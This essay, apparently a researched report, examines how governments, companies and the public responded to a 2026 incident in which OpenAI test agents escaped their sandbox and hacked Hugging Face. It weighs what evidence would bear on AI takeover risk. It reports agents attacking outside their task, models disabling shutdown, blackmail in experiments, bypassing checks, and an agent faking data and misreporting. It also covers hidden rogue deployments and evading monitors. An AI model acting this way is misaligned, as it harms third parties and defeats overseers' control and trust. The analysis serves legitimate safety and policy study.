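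In early June, Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. It directed the government to set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities and invited companies to hand over new models 30 days before release (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

In practice the government soon became more forceful. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models because of a weakness in their safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the break-in. By mid-July the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry body that would set standards for AI companies,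 similar to the one for American stockbrokers.

Several states had gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In July, Illinois enacted a third law, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits. The break-in could not have prompted the Illinois law, which came too soon after OpenAI's admission.

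### Congress and the White House

Two days after the admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the break-in did not inspire it. Lieu partly presented the bill as a direct result of the break-in, but he has also cited the export controls of June 12 in arguing for it, when the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The break-in gave the bill publicity and perhaps led to its earlier introduction.

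The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeys. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the bill, but in *AI #179 Part 2* he points out that a company could easily afford the fine if the alternative were withdrawing its main product.

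The bill would probably not have helped in July. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. Even then, the government could order a shutdown only if someone knew about the attack, and OpenAI learned of it a week after it had ended.

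On August 6, Rep. Ted Lieu said that hacks by AI agents had made the AI Kill Switch Act more urgent and that Congress should pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In late August, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed the bill as in committee.

In July, two other members of Congress, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Mowshowitz, it would have made the main duties in the California and New York laws national, added an emergency shutdown power, and permanently overridden the states' own laws. Trahan later revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists the revised version as one of three major proposals before Congress on December 4.

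All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face.

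None of the three proposals had become law, but they were much stronger than the June executive order, which explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The change since June was therefore in what legislators were willing to propose.

Some legislators investigated OpenAI. On September 10 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Hawley said it was reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes a separate Democratic demand for information.

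Sam Altman's meetings in Congress on July 29, eight days after the admission, seem to have dealt little with the break-in. He was there mainly to preview OpenAI's next model. When a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he answered "not really", according to notes that Mowshowitz reproduces. The headline of Rozen's Reuters report, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (2026), gives the opposite impression. Altman had a reason to play the subject down, and the notes come from a chaotic conversation in a corridor. But if senators had pressed him hard, some of them would probably have told reporters about it.

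Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. By the end of August there were nearly 1,400, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

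The signatories ask for less than the letter's reception suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, explains that it won so many signatures because it requests groundwork rather than a slowdown now, avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown", and does not spell out the full danger. For the same reasons, a company can support the letter and keep training models as before.

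Supporters still think it matters. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, says each company believes that stopping alone would achieve nothing because its competitors would carry on. If every company knows that the others would also stop, regulation becomes much easier, at least within the United States. An agreement with China would still need a treaty and a reliable way to check that both sides were complying. Scott Alexander thinks removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent, so he prefers a coordinated slowdown to one company stopping alone.

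Critics attacked the letter from both sides. Astral Codex Ten paraphrases Nate Soares's reaction as "too little, too late". Investors complained that talk of a slowdown was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies would get rules that protected them from competitors. Alexander put a 30 per cent chance on a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and had used safety groups as a front. Altman then told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording, which supports a milder version of the theory.

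The investors' complaint is partly fair, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect whoever was ahead. But the letter's argument about risk could be right even if the signers benefit. A stronger objection is that the plan is unrealistic. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and the president opposes a slowdown.

The break-in probably made some employees more willing to sign, but the campaign was not new. On June 4 Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and it warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. The letter is more about this kind of automated development than about agents that escape from tests.

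It did win support from politicians. In a statement on August 4, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *STATEMENT*, 2026). His reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped and hacked real organisations. Anthropic's models had not in fact escaped.

A month later, the legislators who led the drafting of the three state laws published their own appeal on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). The employees had asked the government to act, but the legislators asked the AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves. Alexander notes that companies would risk an antitrust lawsuit if they agreed to slow down together. That risk gives them a reason to wait for the government.

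### What the companies changed

Altman announced that OpenAI had paused training, which is the clearest case of anyone halting AI development because of the break-in. He did not say whether the pause covered every model or only the ones involved. It cannot have disrupted the company's plans much, since he was showing politicians its next model the same week. Alexander takes the pause as evidence that the incident was not a marketing stunt, because idle computers cost money, but says he would change his mind if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to rearrange its hardware anyway.

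OpenAI also faced growing calls for disclosure, which Forlini (2026) described on July 24 in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. The company's August report disclosed more than any law required, and with it OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

Some of these changes directly addressed what had failed in July. METR and Redwood Research later tested how OpenAI monitors its own agents and found that it was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

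This fits the prediction by Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah that a warning shot would work mainly through the companies. OpenAI fixed the problems in about three months, while Congress had not yet voted on them. But OpenAI can reverse these changes at any time, and the changes make its agents easier to catch without limiting how capable the agents become.

### Lawsuits and other governments

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the investigation began in the summer and covers privacy policies as well as safety incidents, so the break-in may be only one of its causes.

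On November 16 California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The link to the break-in is much clearer here because the state is suing over the attack itself. If California wins, other companies will have a financial reason to secure their tests, even without new laws.

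Other governments mostly made declarations. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not sign. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). These events fit the earlier comparison with Three Mile Island, which suggested that there would be domestic activity but no treaty.

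In early December 2026, the main binding American rules written for frontier AI developers were the three state laws, none of which originated as a response to the break-in. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

### Polls before and after

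Americans were already worried about AI before July. In Verasight's June survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a risky one. Support was already so high that the break-in could hardly have raised it much further.

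The best comparison comes from YouGov (2026), which asked about the pace of AI roughly seven weeks before OpenAI's admission and again within a week after it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same questions over longer periods.

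| Pollster and answer | Before the admission | After it |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (May 29 to June 1) | 63% (July 25 to 27) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Little different (March) | 53% (September) |
| Navigator Research: wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| Navigator Research: AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

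The YouGov figures show no sign that the break-in made people more worried about the speed of AI. The later poll had a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the small fall may be due to chance. A very large shift would have shown up, but a change of two or three points might not have.

Support for more regulation rose by a tenth between December and October, while the share of people who put AI among their top five issues tripled. The change in priorities matters more to politicians because it is closer to what decides votes. AI was still far behind the cost of living, which 61 per cent put in their top five.

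The public may also have drawn a different lesson from the incidents than AI safety researchers hoped. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Politicians who follow those answers might pass laws against misuse before they address loss of control.

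### The eight criteria applied to the break-in

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* sets out the eight criteria for a successful warning shot but does not apply them to the July break-in. Later events allow a provisional grading.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | The event happened. |
| Timely | Unclear | Ajeya Cotra expects agents to be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. |
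| Visceral | Partly met | It shook Altman and many researchers, but it did not disrupt most people's daily lives. |
| Sudden | Met | OpenAI's admission gave people a single moment, although the worst findings came five weeks later. |
| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised some observers, such as Joshua Gans, but most of the public was already uneasy about AI. |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI identified its own models, so hardly anyone disputes that AI carried out the attack. |
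| Producing backlash | Partly met | Many people asked for limits, but others asked for more AI. |
| Response available | Partly met | Legislators had bills ready on shutdowns and audits, but nobody had a ready way to slow AI development internationally. |

The grade for attribution is generous, because Hawley and the state of California complain about OpenAI's conduct. Such complaints support rules about how companies run their tests more than limits on what they build.

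Calls for more AI began almost at once. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without restrictions, because the leading American models had refused to help analyse the attack. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also asked for $100 million to help his company's users build cyber defences. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that American policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models instead, but thought they might then have to build and provide advanced AI defences themselves. These are reasonable responses to a hacking incident, but most of them would speed up AI development.

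The last criterion shows a gap, because the tools for pacing AI do not exist yet. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges this by asking the government to help develop them. A legislator persuaded by the break-in could support a shutdown bill the same week, but there was no finished international plan to support.

The break-in clearly meets only three of the eight criteria, so it falls short of a standard that requires all of them. No government has so far limited how capable AI systems may become, which is consistent with that grading. Someone who counts audits and incident reports as success would judge the same months more favourably.

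### Why timing does not prove cause

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had a draft eight days before OpenAI's admission. They introduced the bill two days after the admission, but that timing does not show that the break-in produced it.

An incident that makes a response more likely may still not be the main reason for it. Suppose a bill had a 60 per cent chance of reaching Congress by the end of the year without the break-in, and a 90 per cent chance with it. In 100 such cases with the break-in, the bill would reach Congress in 90, but in 60 of those it would have done so anyway. The break-in would have made the difference in 30 of the 90, or one in three. A statement from a politician who had long wanted regulation is even weaker evidence that an incident had an effect. Congressman Greg Casar demanded mandatory testing after OpenAI's admission, but he had already been vocal on the subject.

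Any new regulation could also have other causes. Mythos had alarmed security officials in April, and the export controls in June had shown how few tools the government had. In July a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, though nobody has confirmed that the attackers used AI. Data centres became an issue in the November midterm campaign. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini on July 22 that the break-in might not bring regulation by itself, but that it followed several other "wake-up moments" for American regulators. If he is right, a law would be hard to attribute to any single incident.

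The rise in AI as a political priority has the same problem. The share naming it as a priority grew from 7 to 11 per cent in the eight months to August, or half a point a month. At that rate it would have reached 12 per cent by October, but it reached 21. The nine extra points came after August, when the break-in was already public, and could reflect the outside investigators' findings of August 26, the Senate's questions, the election campaign or AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

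A fair comparison would need a similar group that had not heard about the break-in, which is hard to find because the news reached everyone at once. Surveys offer the best chance. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people interviewed from July 5 to August 1 wanted strict regulation. If enough of them answered before and after the admission on July 21, researchers could compare the two groups while little else had changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished a survey on AI on July 19, so it has an unusually clean baseline if it repeats its questions.

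Researchers could compare drafts of bills from before and after July 21 to see which clauses changed. They could also check whether new sponsors had previously opposed or ignored AI regulation, since their support would be better evidence of the incident's influence than support from long-standing advocates. They would also have to include incidents that led to no regulation. OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape on July 20 that did less harm and got less attention, and it would be a good comparison if the two announcements had not come a day apart.

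Less than five months is also a short time to judge a legislature. Five months after Three Mile Island, President Carter's commission had not reported. Soares's own example of a failed warning shot, the pandemic, has since been followed by a policy change. At the end of July 2026, Mowshowitz noted that the American government had banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, more than six years after the pandemic began. The lack of a federal AI law in December is therefore weak evidence that the break-in will never contribute to one.

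## What evidence would change either view

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to look for evidence that would change one another's minds about AI. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions). The other eleven were safety researchers and well-informed generalists who worried about AI. Over eight weeks they debated online and in moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other side's views.

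*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that worried and sceptical participants hardly persuaded each other. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Misunderstanding can't explain much of this gap, because each group could state the other's best arguments well.

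An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A takeover that left most people alive would not count, so these figures are not estimates of takeover. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

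### Which questions would have moved them

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that events would answer by 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasts and measured how much each answer should change a person's estimate:

value of a question = P(yes) × shift if yes + P(no) × shift if no

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, gives the size of a shift in a risk estimate. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. If AI does learn this by then, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28 per cent, and if it does not, her estimate will fall to about 16 per cent. By this measure, the question of whether AI will learn this is only about 2 per cent as informative as learning for certain whether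 the catastrophe will happen.

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would change their view if the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5 per cent or more, and the worried group would do so if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Those answers would be informative, but they leave open what would persuade the superforecasters and the researchers.

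After that the lists differed. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment and about war between major powers.

The best shared question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. Learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 per cent on average, or a little over one of the 23 percentage points separating them. Most of this reduction would come from a "no", which would make the worried person less worried. A "yes" would move that pair further apart in percentage points.

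The medians also imply how strong each group thought this evidence would be. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 9. For the worried group the implied ratio is only about 1.1, because they already expected such abilities to appear eventually.

The questions explained so little partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. If they did, their estimate should already be higher. The organisers also did not ask what would happen if several surprising things occurred together, which is closer to the situation in 2026.

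### What events have answered since

| Question for 2030 | Chance given in 2023 (worried; sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if yes (worried; sceptics) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 1% | Open |
| Developers disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it "seeks power" | 30%; 5% | 30%; 0.20% | Almost certainly yes |
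| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10%; 20% | 20%; 0.12% | Yes |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17%; 3% | 32%; 0.25% | No |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80%; 10% | 21%; 0.10% | No |

The mathematical question has the clearest answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) describes how Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list. The sceptics had considered this twice as likely as the worried group did, and neither group expected it to change its estimate much.

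OpenAI very probably met the conditions of the shutdown question when it deactivated its research model after the break-in. The study lists hacking as a power-seeking behaviour, and the model almost certainly cost more than $10 million. The question was among the sceptics' five most valuable, and they had given such a shutdown a 5 per cent chance. The medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in both groups, so the two sides roughly agreed on how much such an event should count as evidence.

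A sceptic could still object that the July agents hacked to pass a test and that the question was meant to catch something worse. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this problem. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will imagine a harmless way for the answer to be "yes", while someone who expects danger will imagine an alarming one. They may then seem to disagree about what an event would prove when they are picturing different events.

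The study also corrects a figure from the forum post on convincing warning shots. The sceptics' rise from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent was their response to a single disaster, not to an escalating series. When they spent about an hour on a question about two disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage, their median rose to 1.3 per cent. In ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's estimate rose to 37 per cent after two such disasters. In the longer exercise, their median after the disasters was 17 per cent, lower than the 23 per cent they gave if no such disasters happened. They may have reasoned that governments would respond, but with eleven people in the group, the difference could also be noise.

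These forecasts are more than three years old, and nobody appears to have put similar questions to a large group of experts since the break-in. The institute has since asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, but their answers would not show how an escape or a deception should change an estimate of risk. Asking the same 22 people again would be more useful, because their predictions about their own reactions are on record.

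### Indications and warnings

Intelligence agencies have a different way of deciding in advance what to look for. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts this method to AI. An indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress toward loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour.

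The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift from safe behaviour. These indicators determine the warning level. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, or three indicators in a single case. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

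In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The July break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4. Yet people regained control, which by Verma's criterion would keep it at level 3.

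The scheme gives officials a common vocabulary and a reason to act before a crisis. It is less useful for deciding between the worried and sceptical views, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already found cases of all seven indicators by February 2026. A behaviour that both sides accept has happened can favour one view only if one side expected it more than the other did.

After a coding agent wiped a company's database, it created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as deception and "rudimentary self-preservation logic". But an agent that was trying to make the database look complete, and had no view about its own survival, might have done the same.

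### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* proposes calling a harmful act misalignment if the AI knew it was violating what the user wanted, and a mistake if it did not. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that looked less sinister on investigation. In one experiment, models working on mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals.

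These cases justify caution about any single transcript. They were selected to support the post's argument, so they do not show how often an investigation will find an innocent explanation. Some explanations are also only partly reassuring. A model that blackmails people in 18 per cent of runs is still dangerous, and so is one that takes risks because of an "overzealous drive" to finish a task.

A better approach is to predict what the model would do under each explanation and then check. The post describes a small coding job for the model Kimi K2 Thinking, in which old errors in the code blocked the last step. In 13 per cent of runs, the model got around the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, which is consistent with avoiding work. After cheating, it did not ask for a narrower review of its work, which would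 have suggested that it was also hiding what it had done. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they acknowledged that it might have recognised the test.

By the post's definition, the July break-in was misalignment, because agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. That still does not settle whether similar agents would seek lasting power. METR's list of what an investigation should establish, published a week after OpenAI's admission, goes further. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out:

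- what motivated the agents, and how their reasoning changed during the incident
- whether they took active steps to deceive people
- whether separate copies colluded
- whether they would have done something more severe in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes address that cause

The August inquiry largely answered the questions about motive, deception and collusion, but it could not answer the last two, which matter most for takeover. To answer those, investigators would have to rerun the models in new situations and search the training data for similar incidents. The most demanding test METR suggests is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. If agents stopped attacking outsiders once their developer had removed rewards for break-ins from training, the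 sceptics would have a much stronger case that the fault is ordinary and repairable.

### What each view predicts

Neither side has formally committed itself to the predictions below, but they follow from arguments each has made.

| Possible observation | What the worried view predicts | What the sceptical view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour outside tests that invite hacking | It happens in ordinary work, and gets worse as agents improve | Serious cases stay confined to badly designed tests and impossible tasks |
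| Goals that outlast a task | Some agents keep or hide access after their score is final | Agents stop once nothing they do can affect the score |
| Resistance to shutdown | Some resistance survives a clear instruction that shutdown comes first | It disappears when the instruction is clear |
| Recurrence after developers fix the cause | Misbehaviour returns in another form or becomes harder to see | The fix holds, even in situations the developers did not train for |
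| A long quiet period under good monitoring | Unlikely if agents are impatient, but likely if they are patient | Likely |

The table leaves out the amount of damage because that depends heavily on the target. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the July agents might have done far more harm if they had chosen a more critical and less secure target. Harm to a hospital, for example, would have made the incident worse without revealing anything new about the agents' goals.

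The most telling evidence would be an agent pursuing a goal after its task had ended, because reward hacking alone does not predict that. The July 19 agents used access that earlier agents had left behind, but this shows only that the access lasted. To test for lasting goals, researchers could tell an agent that its score was final and that no further test was coming, then leave it with spare time and a way to start hidden copies of itself. Inaction would support the sceptics, but if the agent repeatedly made copies and hid them, sceptics would need a new explanation. Researchers would have to vary the wording and setting, since an agent that suspected a trap might behave well, and one that treated the exercise as a puzzle might misbehave without having a lasting goal.

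Showing that a repair has stopped an incident from recurring takes many trials. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox in 1 run in 100 still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without an escape. If a company reports a clean result after only 20 runs, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. The company should also test the agent on tasks unlike those it used for the repair.

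A period without detected incidents is stronger evidence when the monitoring is better. Suppose a worried expert believes that agents inside a company make three attempts a year to set up a hidden deployment. If the company's monitors have a 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt, they would miss all three in about a third of years, so a year without detections is weak evidence against the expert's belief. If they have a 90 per cent chance, they would miss all three only once in 1,000 years, and the expert should give up that belief after a year without detections. These figures assume that the chance of catching each attempt is independent of the others. That is doubtful, because an agent that finds a gap in the monitoring can use it every time.

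Companies can estimate how much misbehaviour their monitors catch by having people or agents deliberately try to get past them. METR did this at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in the autumn, and found new weaknesses both times. It also warned on October 6 that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as critical security systems. Until companies close such gaps, a few months without reported incidents will be weak evidence for either side.

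### Cotra's forecast as a dated test

Ajeya Cotra's forecast comes closest to setting a deadline in this debate. At the end of August 2026, she wrote in a post quoted by Platformer that within six months (by about the end of February 2027), the most advanced agents "will likely be capable" of setting up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment.

Her forecast is about agents' ability to carry out a rogue deployment, so it will not have been proved wrong if nobody has discovered one by March 1. Capable agents might not have tried, or might have succeeded without being discovered. A brief intrusion like the one on July 19 would not prove the forecast right either, because the company noticed it and shut the agents down.

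A fair test would give the strongest internal models a realistic copy of a company's systems, with its usual monitoring, and instruct them to set up a deployment and keep it hidden. The judges would have to set the standard for success beforehand, perhaps that the deployment runs for 30 days and survives one determined search by staff who know something may be there. The forecast would come true if agents met this standard in a reasonable share of attempts, or if a company found a real hidden deployment that had lasted as long. It would be wrong if the best models had a fair chance and staff caught them within days nearly every time.

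METR's May assessment provides a baseline: it judged that agents could not keep such a deployment going once people seriously looked for it. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR designed that assessment to be repeated, so a new edition early in 2027 could come close to settling the matter. If METR found that agents could now withstand a serious search, the best shared question in the 2023 study would also be much closer to a "yes", nearly four years before its deadline.

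Two features of the forecast could make its result hard to interpret. Cotra made an exception for companies that dramatically improve their security, so a failed attempt might reflect better defences rather than weaker agents. Running the same test against the defences of August 2026 would show which. The word "likely" also allows for some misses. Suppose someone is evenly divided between Cotra's view, which puts the chance of success by February at 70 per cent, and a sceptical view, which puts it at 20 per cent. A hit should raise their confidence in Cotra's view to 78 per cent, and a miss should lower it to 27 per cent. Either would be a large change, but it would apply only to her view of how fast agents are improving, because the forecast doesn't test the later steps to takeover.

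### What would show that warnings move governments

The 2023 study also recorded what both groups expected of governments before any of the incidents of 2026. The worried group gave an 80 per cent chance that the United States would require testing before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10 per cent. For an enforced international pause of at least six months, they gave 5 and 3 per cent respectively. They gave 25 and 15 per cent for an organisation that included the United States and China, checked compliance with AI safety standards and understood extinction risk. If governments do much more than the groups expected by 2030, incidents will be an obvious possible reason.

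These baselines are rough. The sceptics gave a 15 per cent chance that the American government would be implementing at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. When they had more time and a slightly different question, they gave a 50 per cent chance for at least five of the same twelve, which should have been less likely.

The new U.S. Congress in January 2027 offers an earlier test. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If they keep the strong provisions, and new supporters cite the break-in, that would suggest the warning had a lasting effect. If the bills come back weaker or not at all, the attention of late 2026 probably faded before it could produce a law. Hearings are poor evidence either way. METR lists written testimony on AI agent incidents that its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate on September 30, which shows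 that senators were interested but not that they would vote for a bill.

The response to the next serious incident would be even more informative. If warnings lead governments to act, a larger incident with an equally clear cause should bring a stronger response than the July break-in did. If no new binding rule followed within a year, that would be strong evidence for Soares's pessimism. Rules that only required companies to secure their tests would support the weaker claim that warnings bring some kind of regulation. Limits on how capable AI systems may become would support the claim campaigners care about most.

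Government action could in turn change estimates of the danger. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 did so because politicians and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them had come to think it "somewhat likely" that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt rules that meaningfully reduced the risk. By the same reasoning, continued inaction should raise those estimates again. But a new law would not always lower them, because governments might pass it only after AI had become more alarming. This may be one reason why a "yes" on compulsory testing would have left the median estimate in both groups unchanged.
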